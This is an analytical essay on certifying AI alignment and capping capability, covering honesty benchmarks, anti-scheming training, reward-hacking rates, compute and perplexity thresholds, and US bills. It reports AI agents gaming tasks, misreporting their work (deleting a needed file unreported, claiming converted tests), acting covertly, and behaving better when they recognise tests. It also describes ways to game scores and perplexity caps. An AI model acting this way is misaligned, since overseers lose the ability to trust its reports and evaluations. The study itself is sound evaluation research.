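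The benchmark has more than 1,500 items. *Depth-Wise Activation Steering for Honest Language Models* (2025) lists their six types. Some test whether a model will hide facts given in its private instructions, make up statistics or stand by a falsehood it has already told. Ren and colleagues found that larger models were more accurate but not more honest.

Later results vary widely. In the *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026), Meta's Code World Model scored about 45%, similar to most of the other models in the comparison, while OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b scored 88.3%. *Replicating the MASK benchmark on the latest frontier models*, a blog post from June 2026, notes that results had been reported for only a few of the frontier models released since the benchmark came out.

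The scoring rule depends partly on what honesty means. Suppose a model answers 100 items, telling the truth on 30, lying on 40 and dodging the question on 30. Ren and colleagues subtract the share of lies from 100%, which gives 60%. The report on Code World Model describes its score as the proportion of honest responses, which would be 30% if dodges don't count as honest. Someone who thinks honesty only means not lying will prefer the first figure, while someone who thinks it includes candour will prefer the second, because the customer still doesn't know about the forced labour. The company may object to either, since it told the model to protect its image. A model that follows instructions may have to lie, so improving it in one sense of alignment can make it worse in another.

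The measure also has validity problems. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) notes that the benchmark checks one proposition per item, so it misses a model that is truthful about that proposition but lies about something else. When another AI model judged whether whole conversations contained a lie, it often disagreed with the benchmark's labels and frequently found lies in conversations labelled honest, though it may have been wrong in some cases. The paper considers the benchmark less vulnerable when researchers use it to compare models, because a large difference between two models should still be apparent. This may help a buyer choosing between products, but a pass mark requires each score to be accurate.

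It is also unclear how far a good score carries over to other settings. *Lies We Can See* (2026) ran the benchmark on 12 models and compared their scores with how often each model won as the impostor in a social deception game. It found no statistically significant link and does not claim that the score predicts success in the game. With only 12 models, the study could easily have missed a real link, and lying in a game whose rules call for it is hardly dishonest.

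Developers can also raise the score. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) describes adjusting a model's internal activity while it writes, which raised Llama-3.3-70B's score from 53.6% to 81.2%. The gains were largest on widely known facts and smaller on invented statistics. The model may really have become more honest, since the researchers had developed the method on other scenarios. But 1,000 of the test items are public, and a company that needed 80% for a certificate could train on them.

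### Covert behaviour before and after training

A model has a hidden aim if it pursues a goal that its developers didn't intend and conceals this from them. Nobody can yet read a model's aims directly, so researchers look for behaviour that such an aim might produce.

In September 2025, OpenAI and Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI models for deception, published *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training*. They counted "covert actions", such as secretly breaking a rule or deliberately doing badly on a test, as a proxy for hidden aims. They trained two OpenAI models to read and reason about a set of principles against such conduct before acting, then tested them in 26 evaluations that differed from the training.

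| Model | Covert actions before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| o3 | 13% | 0.4% |
| o4-mini | 8.7% | 0.3% |

The rates fell about thirtyfold, but the researchers warned that the models sometimes recognised that they were being tested. They also found that this awareness made the models act covertly less often.

Suppose a model recognises 90% of tests and never misbehaves in those, but acts covertly in 4% of the runs it believes are real work. Its measured rate of covert action is 0.4%. If it never mistakes real work for a test, its rate in real work is 4%, ten times as high. These numbers are invented, and nothing shows that o3's gap was this large, but a committee that saw only the measured rate couldn't rule out a gap of this size.

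A pass mark could make this worse. A developer under pressure to reduce the measured rate can train the model until testers find fewer covert actions, but the model may have learned either to stop acting covertly or to act covertly only when nobody is likely to notice. The UK AI Security Institute, a government research body, reported in December 2026 that frontier models are becoming harder to oversee.

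### How often agents cheat

Cheating on a task is easier to observe than a hidden aim. Researchers call it reward hacking when an agent gets a good score without doing the job properly. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes a test in which an agent had to free up space in shared storage. The agent deleted a large file that another team was still using and finished without reporting it.

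That test comes from Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which the AI security company launched in December 2026. Gray Swan ran 20 models through 25 scenarios and published the average share of runs in which each cheated. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had the lowest rate, 0.8%, and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash the highest, 62.8%. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5 both cheated in 4.1% of runs, and Google's Gemini 4 Neon in 8.0%. Faisal reports that Gray Swan pays for these public tests itself but also sells private ones to AI developers.

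Other testers have found quite different rates on other tasks:

- UK AISI counts it as cheating when a model goes outside the task's scope or does something the rules prohibit. In its cybersecurity tests, OpenAI's GPT-5.4 tried to cheat in 67 of 475 runs, or 14.1%, and Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview in 7.8% (茄子 (2026), in *最新安全评估报告*, gives the counts). UK AISI regards its rates as lower bounds, because its automated monitor may miss some cases.
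- Claude Opus 4.6 tried to cheat in about 80% of attempts on an early version of one set of programming tasks, a finding by the evaluation group METR that appears in MIRI's *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (2026).
- Selena Zhang and colleagues at the research organisation Transluce examined 8,600 real coding sessions. According to Zhang (2026), in *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild*, agents seriously misrepresented their success in around 2% of them. One agent announced that it had converted a set of software tests, although it had deleted one that it couldn't convert.

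Asking models whether they broke the rules doesn't help much. In UK AISI's study, models that had broken them admitted it less than half the time, according to The Next Web's *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*.

The wording of a task makes a large difference to how models behave. *Every Model Cheats* (Kouremetis, 2026) reports an experiment at the security company Dreadnode with 22 models and 23 hacking tasks. Strict instructions against cheating reduced it from 33.0% to 8.5% of runs, but made it more common in four models. In *Reward-Hacking is potentially ill-defined*, Hoang (2026) repeated a test that asked OpenAI's Astra to show "your ability" at chess. Astra used a chess program in all 20 games. When Hoang defined "your own ability" as what the model could work out for itself, Astra used the program in none of five games.

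Five games is a very small sample, since a model that cheated 45% of the time would still have a 5% chance of playing five honest ones. But the result raises a fair question about what the original test measured. Astra also didn't disclose the program in its final answers, which looks bad under either wording. Still, misreading an ambiguous instruction is a different fault from knowingly breaking a rule, and the same figure can include both.

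### What a threshold on cheating would certify

If a committee set a pass mark of 5% on Gray Swan's test, GPT-6.2 Astra would pass comfortably. Claude Opus 5.5 would also pass, with 4.1%, but Faisal gives the margin of error as 1.2% to 7.8%, so it might fail a second round of testing.

An average can also hide where the cheating happens. A model that cheats in 20% of the runs of one scenario and never in the other 24 scores 0.8%, the same as a model that cheats in 0.8% of runs in every scenario. If the one bad scenario involves deleting other people's files, a company with a lot of shared storage should avoid the first model but may find the second acceptable.

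An accurate certificate would state that a particular version of a model, given particular instructions, cheated in fewer than 5% of runs on 25 named scenarios. It would not show that the model is honest or has no hidden aims. A model with a hidden aim might have no reason to cheat on ordinary tasks. Cheating doesn't prove a hidden aim either, since the model may have no aim beyond a good score.

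The narrow certificate would still help buyers avoid the worst models, since the gap between 0.8% and 62.8% is too large to be mostly noise. Gray Swan also keeps its test items private, which makes them harder to train on. But other laboratories would need access to the items, under a confidentiality agreement, to check whether different assessors get the same results.

### How many trials a low rate needs

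For an agent that handles money or medical records, 5% is far too high. A regulator might ask for evidence that it fails less than once in 10,000 runs. If the true failure rate is *p*, the chance of seeing no failures in *n* independent trials is (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>. To rule out a rate of 1 in 10,000 with 95% confidence, this chance must be no more than 5%:

(1 − 0.0001)<sup>*n*</sup> ≤ 0.05, so *n* ≥ ln(0.05) / ln(0.9999) ≈ 29,956.

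The tester therefore needs about 30,000 trials without a failure. A handy approximation is 3 divided by the rate.

| Failure rate to rule out | Trials needed with no failures | Trials needed with one failure |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | about 300 | about 470 |
| 1 in 1,000 | about 3,000 | about 4,700 |
| 1 in 10,000 | about 30,000 | about 47,000 |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | about 3 million | about 4.7 million |

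UK AISI did 475 runs of GPT-5.4. Even if the model had never cheated, the runs would have shown only that its cheating rate was below about 0.6%. A rate of 1 in 10,000 would still mean 100 failures a day for an agent that handles a million tasks a day.

Thirty thousand runs are affordable at $2 each, or $60,000 in total. Making them independent is much harder. A tester could run each of 25 scenarios 1,200 times, but runs of the same scenario tend to turn out alike. Survey statisticians estimate the effective number of trials as *n* / (1 + (*m* − 1)ρ), where *n* is the total number of runs, *m* is the number of runs per scenario and ρ is how strongly runs of the same scenario resemble each other, from 0 to 1. If ρ is only 0.1, the 30,000 runs are equivalent to about 250 independent ones. A tester who saw no failures could then rule out failure rates above roughly 1.2%, rather than the 0.01%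 that 30,000 independent runs would allow.

The tests must also resemble real use. Suppose they represent 99% of what customers do with an agent. The agent could pass every test and still fail every time in the untested 1%, so its overall failure rate could be about 1%, a hundred times the limit. If models behave better when they recognise a test, the results will understate the failure rate even for tasks that the tester did think of.

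Someone also has to spot the failures. *EvilGenie* (Lynch and Rosenfeld, 2025) found that an AI judge was highly effective at detecting cheating in programming tasks in unambiguous cases. If such a judge wrongly flagged 1 clean run in 1,000, a human would have about 30 false alarms to check, which is manageable. Missed failures are a bigger problem, since nobody knows to look for them. NIST reviewed by hand every case of successful cheating its tool found in its study, but warned that the tool may have missed others and that its figures are detections, not "an absolute claim about the behavior of any model".

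### Is any alignment property ready for a pass mark?

People who want pass-or-fail standards now can argue that companies are already giving agents access to email, code and payments, and that buyers will choose between agents with or without a standard. The camps agree on many clear cases. Hardly anyone defends an agent that ignores a stop button, tells a customer something it doesn't believe or claims to have finished work that it deleted. A standard that excluded only the worst products would do some good without settling what alignment means.

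Opponents can reply that the most dangerous failures are the ones a model would conceal from a tester. Some AI models apparently behave better when they recognise that they are being tested, a problem that doesn't arise with helmets. A certificate for "no hidden aims" might also lead a company to reduce its own monitoring, which would give more freedom to a model that had learned to pass the test.

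Both sides have a good case, but about different properties. The table uses the eight readiness criteria to rate the narrow version of each property that people can test now.

| Criterion | Controllability (the controls work) | Honesty (no lies under pressure) | Absence of hidden aims |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement on clear cases | Yes | Yes, except for evasion and role-play | For gross sabotage |
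| Valid measure | Yes, for stopping | Partly | No |
| Reliable assessors | Probably, but needs a trial | Doubtful | Only in clear cases |
| Survives optimisation | Mostly | Doubtful | No |
| Legitimate body for the threshold | Partly | No | No |
| Use in practice | Some | In research | In research and by some developers |
| Affordable revision | Yes | Yes | Yes, while no law relies on it |
| Representation | Weak | Weak | Weak |

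Controllability is rated "partly" on the legitimate-body criterion because EU legislators require that people overseeing a high-risk AI system be able to halt it with a stop button or something similar, but don't specify how fast it must stop. The ratings for representation are a judgement based on who has done the work so far. AI companies, researchers and technical committees have done most of it, and the rejected applicants have had little involvement.

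On these ratings, a committee could write a property standard for stopping a particular kind of system, once a public body had set the time limit and several laboratories had tried the test. ISO and the IEC have the vocabulary and framework in TS 8200, and IEEE published a standard on fail-safe design for autonomous systems, IEEE 7009, in 2024. The new standard's title should mention stopping or intervention, because buyers might take "controllable AI" to mean that someone had shown the system would never resist correction. For corrigibility, a committee could at present write a vocabulary and a set of known failures to test for.

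A standard could specify a test method for honesty under pressure without setting a pass mark. The method would specify how testers determine what a model believes, and would report lies, evasions and truthful answers separately, so that each camp could calculate the score it prefers. A standard could treat cheating on tasks the same way. NIST's transcript reviews could supply part of the method, and its August 2026 draft on building evaluations could help organisations choose scenarios that resemble their own use. Testers would have to publish the exact instructions along with the cheating rate, since changing the wording can reduce cheating by three-quarters.

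For hidden aims, a committee can currently defend no more than a process standard. It could require developers to look for covert behaviour before release and whenever they change a model, to let outsiders repeat the search, and to publish how often they found it before and after any training meant to reduce it. Developers should also report how often the model appeared to recognise a test. A company could do all this and still release a model with a hidden aim, so the certificate should record only that the company searched and what it found.

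## Applying the criteria to limits on AI capability

Nobody can yet certify that a powerful AI model has no hidden aims, so some legislators and developers want to limit how capable models become until people can oversee them better. But a rule against models that are "too dangerous" would leave each assessor to decide what that means. The worst harms people fear, such as an engineered pandemic, have not happened, so researchers cannot count them the way they count workplace injuries. People who agree about what a model can do may still disagree about how much risk is worth taking.

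Rules therefore use measurable stand-ins that people expect to rise with the danger. The main candidates are the computing power used to train a model, how well it predicts text, and how it performs in tests of dangerous abilities.

### Training compute

Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations a developer uses to train a model. A common rule of thumb is to multiply the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the model) by the number of tokens (words or pieces of words) in the training data, and then by six. Training a model with 200 billion parameters on 10 trillion tokens takes about 1.2 × 10<sup>25</sup> operations.

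That is just above the threshold in the EU's AI Act, which presumes that a general-purpose model poses a systemic risk if its training took more than 10<sup>25</sup> operations. The provider must then notify the European Commission, assess and reduce the risks, and report serious incidents. The same model is far below the threshold of 10<sup>26</sup> in SB 53, California's 2025 law on frontier AI. Developers may cross either threshold, but doing so brings extra duties.

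Compute meets several of the readiness criteria. Legislators chose both thresholds, developers can predict whether a model will cross them, and two auditors with access to the same records should get similar totals. Compute does worse on validity. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, disclosed in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026 used fewer than 10<sup>26</sup> operations. Some of these models advanced the frontier. Developers keep their compute figures secret, and outsiders had typically guessed higher.

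California's threshold therefore misses some of the models it was presumably meant to catch, though it may still catch the very largest. A commenter in the forum thread *backslashN's Shortform* (2026) points out that "most" does not rule out that Anthropic's biggest models used more.

Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, said that the company called 10<sup>26</sup> a starting point when it supported SB 53 and has recommended 10<sup>25</sup> since June, according to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026). He expected the lower number to affect Anthropic more than most of its competitors because he thinks the company trains more efficiently than they do.

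Lowering the compute threshold helps only for a while. Suppose better methods cut the compute needed for a given level of ability by two-thirds each year. A model that needs 10<sup>26</sup> operations in one year can then be matched two years later with about 1.1 × 10<sup>25</sup>, so a tenfold cut in the threshold offsets roughly two years of progress. The EU partly addresses this by letting the Commission designate a model below the threshold if its abilities justify it, and change the threshold itself.

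### Perplexity

On 30 November 2026, OpenAI leaders Sam Altman and Greg Brockman called for developers to agree on evolving limits to how far AI may exceed human ability, and to show adequate safeguards before passing each limit. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had suggested a yardstick eight days earlier in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026).

Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text before developers train it further to follow instructions or solve problems. Testers show the model a text it has not seen, one token at a time, and record the probability it gave to the token that actually came next. If the text has *N* tokens and *p*<sub>i</sub> is the probability for token *i*,

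loss = −(1/*N*) × (ln *p*<sub>1</sub> + ln *p*<sub>2</sub> + … + ln *p*<sub>N</sub>), and perplexity = exp(loss).

For example, if a model gives three tokens in a text probabilities of 50%, 25% and 12.5%, its average loss is 1.39 nats (the unit for natural logarithms) and its perplexity is 4. On average, it is as uncertain as if it were choosing among four equally likely tokens. A loss of 2.0 nats gives a perplexity of 7.4, and a loss of 1.8 gives 6.0.

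OpenAI measures its models' loss on internal code that it keeps out of training. The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026) reports that this loss was about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 (a perplexity of 2.7) and that models began to solve open mathematical problems once it reached about 0.76 (a perplexity of 2.1). In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) calculate that OpenAI's loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026 and has since fallen by about 0.156 a year, seven times as fast.

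Perplexity has remained informative while many AI benchmarks became obsolete, as Lorica (2026) notes in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*. It should also reflect better training methods, which a count of operations does not measure.

### Kaplan's objections

Kaplan replied on 4 December. He welcomed OpenAI's data, published Anthropic's own loss curve and offered to work on shared measures, but he saw three problems with using loss as a limit.

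First, loss misses much of what makes a model capable, because developers measure it before reinforcement learning, the training stage that rewards a model for good results. The figures below, from The Rupture Brief and oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026), compare the loss of four OpenAI models with their scores on Anthropic's index of overall capability.

| Model | Loss before reinforcement learning | Capability index |
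|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

A cap at a loss of 0.89 would have allowed o3 and forbidden GPT-4.5, which scored 12 points lower.

The second problem is that developers can change a model's perplexity without changing its ability. *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) gives the extreme example of a model that never outputs the letter Z, which has infinite perplexity but could still be extremely capable. A subtler method is to make the model assign far too low a probability to one token in every hundred. If this adds 20 nats to the loss on each of those tokens, the average loss rises from 1.8 to 2.0. The model would seem further from the limit than before, although it predicts the other 99 tokens just as well.

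Kaplan's third and most serious objection is that developers who could not lower their loss would put more effort into reinforcement learning, which he thinks "may be a more dangerous path". This worry is reasonable, because a developer that rewards results can accidentally reward cheating. If he is right, a cap on perplexity would not only be incomplete but would also push research toward a more dangerous method.

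### Would a perplexity cap still slow things down?

Pachocki had anticipated part of this. He proposed limits based on "perplexity and other measurements", and acknowledged that perplexity ignores later training and is hard to compare between companies. Larsen and colleagues, who wrote two days before Kaplan's reply, also accept that the measure is incomplete and open to gaming. They still support a cap, as long as a reasonable third party judges compliance, because they think people would notice the worst gaming and could then improve the rule.

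Ivanov's *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%* provides some evidence on how much a cap would achieve. It studied 19 reasoning models whose weights anyone can download. Among models with the same perplexity, scores on a public capability index rose by 6.9 points a year, compared with 13.3 points a year for the best open models overall. If the same held under a cap, an advance that now takes 12 months would take about 23, though it could be anywhere from 16 to 34.

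Ivanov says the result may not apply to the leading companies' models, and that a cap could at most halve the speed. The models in the study came from developers who were free to improve both stages of training. As Kaplan argues, under a cap they would move staff and computers to the uncapped stage.

A cap would also leave companies free to discover better training methods and save them for later. Larsen and colleagues call this an overhang, and warn that a company that broke the agreement could catch up very quickly. They would also limit research on training methods, though compliance with that limit would be much harder to check than a loss figure.

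The comparison problem is easier to solve. Suppose two models predict the same 1,000 characters equally well, each with a total loss of 500 nats, but one splits the text into 250 tokens and the other into 200. Their losses per token are 2.0 and 2.5 nats, which give perplexities of 7.4 and 12.2. If testers divide by characters instead, both models score 0.5 nats per character. An outside body could also test every company's models on a secret text, whereas at present each company uses its own code.

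A committee could therefore write a test method for perplexity fairly soon. OpenAI has tracked it since at least 2019, so practical experience is plentiful, and a trial on a shared text would show whether laboratories get the same results. A pass mark would be harder to justify because perplexity is at best a partial measure of capability and gives little direct information about danger. It also hasn't been tested where developers have a reason to distort it, and nobody with a public mandate has chosen a limit. The OpenAI essays name no outside verifier, according to The Rupture Brief, and the people who would live with the consequences have had no part in the discussion.

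Kaplan's post proposes outside evaluators, but they can't help much if the company controls what they may publish. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic's stated reason was that the information could help competitors move faster. METR could still share its highest-level conclusions, but readers could not check them against the redacted evidence.

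### Tests of dangerous capabilities

Developers can also test directly for the dangerous abilities. In one kind of test, novices attempt simulated versions of the main steps in a biological attack, some with access to the model and some without, and the testers compare the two groups' success rates. A technical report by the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, describes such tests and explains how companies use them in their safety frameworks. A company specifies in advance which abilities would pose an intolerable risk without further safeguards, then decides what it must do if a model has them.

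These frameworks usually sort abilities into tiers. In OpenAI's 2025 framework, a model reached "High" if it could amplify existing routes to severe harm and "Critical" if it could create new ones. A High model needed safeguards before release, and a Critical one needed them during development. Anthropic used numbered AI Safety Levels, and Google DeepMind used "critical capability levels". All three covered weapons and cyberattacks, but nobody could convert a level in one framework into a level in another. For biological weapons, OpenAI asked whether a model gave novices "meaningful" help, and Anthropic asked whether it "significantly" helped people with basic technical training, but neither word corresponds to a number.

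The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, makes the tiers more alike in form. Providers can voluntarily use it to show that they comply with the AI Act. Its safety chapter, for models with systemic risk, names four risks that every signatory must address: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. For these, signatories normally define measurable tiers based mainly on what a model can do, including at least one tier that the model has not reached. But each company sets its own boundaries between tiers and its own acceptable level of risk, so this part of the code works like a process standard.

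The same measurements can lead to opposite verdicts. Suppose two companies run the trial with novices:

| | Succeed without the model | Succeed with it | Difference | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Company A | 10% | 25% | 15 points | 2.5 |
| Company B | 40% | 60% | 20 points | 1.5 |

If the tier begins where a model doubles the success rate, only company A's model reaches it. If it begins at an increase of 18 points, only company B's does. Each company could choose the rule that keeps its own model below the tier and describe that model's help as not significant.

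Small trials make the results harder to interpret. If company A had 40 novices in each group, and four succeeded without the model and ten with it, the 95% confidence interval for the difference would run from about −1 to 31 percentage points. The trial couldn't rule out that the model made no difference, or that it quadrupled the novices' chances. A failed attempt also may not show that a model lacks an ability, since the testers may have used the model badly or it may have held back.

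In early 2025, Open Philanthropy, a grantmaker, warned in a request for research proposals that capability evaluations were "not on track" for the role people expected of them. These tests have better content validity than compute or perplexity because they measure capabilities people fear. But they are less reliable, and a developer can learn the result only after training the model.

### Three proposals in the US Congress

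By early December 2026, members of Congress had put forward three major proposals on frontier AI, none of which had become law. Hashim, Irwin and Ford explain in *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026) that each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, establish a system of evaluations and let the government block dangerous models. None would override stronger state laws.

| Proposal | Who tests the models | What developers must meet |
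|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act (Rep. Lori Trahan) | Independent verification organisations | No binding federal safety standards |
| MONITOR Act (Sen. Adam Schiff) | Independent verification organisations | Approval before an advanced model's release |
| SAFE AI Act (Reps. Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy) | Government evaluators inside the companies | Safety standards set by the government |

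The FRONTIER Act began in July as a bipartisan bill with requirements that varied by developer size, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). Independent organisations could test more models than a small government office, but without a binding standard they may choose different tests, and a developer can look for the most lenient one. The MONITOR Act also relies on such organisations, but a developer would still need approval for a release, so somebody with a public mandate would make the final decision.

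The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, is the only one of the three with a Republican backer, and it deals most directly with capability limits. It would let CAISI, the AI testing centre at NIST, require companies to specify and obey "bounds on the rate of growth in capabilities" or on what they put into developing frontier models. CAISI could also require them to maintain set levels of human oversight. Hashim and colleagues conclude that CAISI could in effect ban fully automated AI research.

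This wording could cover a limit on either compute or perplexity, so Congress would not have to choose which measure stands in for capability, and CAISI could replace one that stopped working. It also seems to let companies specify the initial bounds. A company would have an incentive to propose a bound it didn't expect to reach, so CAISI would need its own measurements to tell whether the bound would limit the company.

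### An imperfect threshold now, or a better one later?

The best argument for acting now is the speed of change. Most of the SAFE AI Act's measures would start 18 months after it became law. If the loss of OpenAI's models kept falling at its 2026 rate, it would drop by 0.23 in that time, as much as it fell from GPT-3.5 to the first models that solved open mathematical problems. That rate is based on less than a year of data, and loss can't fall forever. But a committee that waited several years for a valid measure of danger would probably be measuring a very different technology. The Commerce Secretary could issue the bill's emergency orders almost immediately, which would cover part of the gap before most measures start.

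Developers will also soon face outside checks, with or without a standard. Mascellino (2026) reports in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* that six AI companies signed a voluntary accord with President Trump in September on internal controls, audits and board oversight. Hashim and colleagues add that a White House task force has given frontier developers until 31 December to hire external safety auditors. Without a common method, each auditor will have to decide what to measure.

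But a bad threshold can also do harm. Legislators may assume that models below 10<sup>26</sup> operations need little attention, and a perplexity cap may speed up the kind of training that worries Kaplan. Companies that helped write a threshold may also defend it later. Anthropic and OpenAI both have commercial interests here, and expertise doesn't guarantee that a company will propose strong rules. In October, Hashim (2026) argued in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* that a draft bill Anthropic had circulated was much weaker than the FRONTIER Act.

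How good a threshold needs to be depends on what happens when a model crosses it. If crossing it only triggers tests and a report, the developer of a harmless model spends some extra time and money. Legislators can also catch more dangerous models by using several triggers, such as 10<sup>25</sup> operations *or* a high score on a capability index. A model like o3 could then face scrutiny regardless of its loss. I think the evidence is good enough for thresholds of this kind now, provided a public body can update them every year.

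A limit that stops development needs much stronger evidence, because a mistake could halt the wrong model and drive research towards a riskier method. Perplexity alone is not strong enough evidence. If a government decided that the danger was too urgent to wait for better evidence, it could still impose a temporary limit that also covered reinforcement learning, named an independent judge and expired unless legislators renewed it. That would be a political decision made under uncertainty, and a standards body should not present it as a technical finding.

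Standards bodies could meanwhile make all of these decisions easier by agreeing on how to measure capability. A test method for perplexity could specify a shared secret text, loss measured per character and a check for deliberately hidden ability. A method for trials with novices could require companies to publish the two success rates, the number of participants and how much help they had. Regulators in Brussels and Washington could then apply different thresholds to the same results.
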